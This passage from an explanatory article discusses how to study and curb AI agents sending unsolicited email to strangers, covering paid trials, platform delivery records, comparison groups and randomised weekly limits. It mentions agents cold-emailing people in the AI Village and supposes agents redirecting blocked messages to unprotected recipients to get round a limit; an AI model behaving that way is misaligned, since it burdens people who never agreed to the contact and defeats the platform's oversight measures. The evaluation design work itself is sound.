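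The 480 people in the road experiments had all given informed consent, and a university committee had approved the research. Each person received £4.50, plus up to £2 for quick journeys. Researchers could run a similar trial of email by paying volunteers to use a special inbox for a week. But volunteers who have agreed to receive emails from agents, and are paid to read them, may be much more patient than Pike was. The special inbox would also contain no real notes from neighbours that they could miss.

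The AI Village now bans contacting strangers, so researchers can no longer study cold emails there. Kapoor and colleagues cite emails sent there before the ban as a reason to have a second agent watch for problems during an evaluation. An ordinary program could do much of the monitoring for crowding by counting the messages to each person and stopping the trial when any count reaches a fixed limit.

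### What evidence from real platforms would need

A platform whose agents already write to strangers could learn a lot about whether a remedy works without sending extra email. It would need delivery records showing which agent wrote to whom, for which owner, when, and whether the message arrived. Because one person may hear from agents on several platforms, the records would ideally cover all those platforms. The platform would also have to choose the study period in advance and have something to compare the results with.

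Comparing counts from before and after a remedy at one platform provides only weak evidence that the remedy worked. People tend to complain during their worst week, and the next week is likely to be better even if nobody does anything. The platform may also change at the same time. The number of agents on iLands almost tripled between September and October 2026, so if total emails had stayed constant, the average per agent would have fallen by about 65%. The agents may also have received a new model or moved from email to contact forms. Even a real change can have several explanations. Kapoor and colleagues note that Apple's app reviews seem to have slowed, possibly because of coding agents, but the rate of new apps is still well below its 2016 peak.

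A comparison group rules out some of these explanations. Suppose emails per recipient fall from 10 to 6 a week on a platform that introduces a contact log, but from 10 to 7 on a similar platform that doesn't. The log then probably accounts for about 1 of the 4 fewer emails. This works only if the two platforms would have changed in the same way without the log.

Choosing at random would be better, but choosing recipients at random can make a limit look effective when it only shifts messages to other people. Suppose 1,000 people each get ten messages a week, and a platform then lets only two reach each person in one half. If agents send the blocked messages to the other half instead, those people get 18 each. The trial would find a difference of 16 messages per person, although the platform is delivering as many as before.

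The platform could instead apply the limit to everyone in randomly chosen weeks and to nobody in the others. Refused agents would then have no unprotected people to turn to on that platform, and the limit would never add to anyone's mail. But each week would count as only one observation, so 20 observations would take nearly five months.
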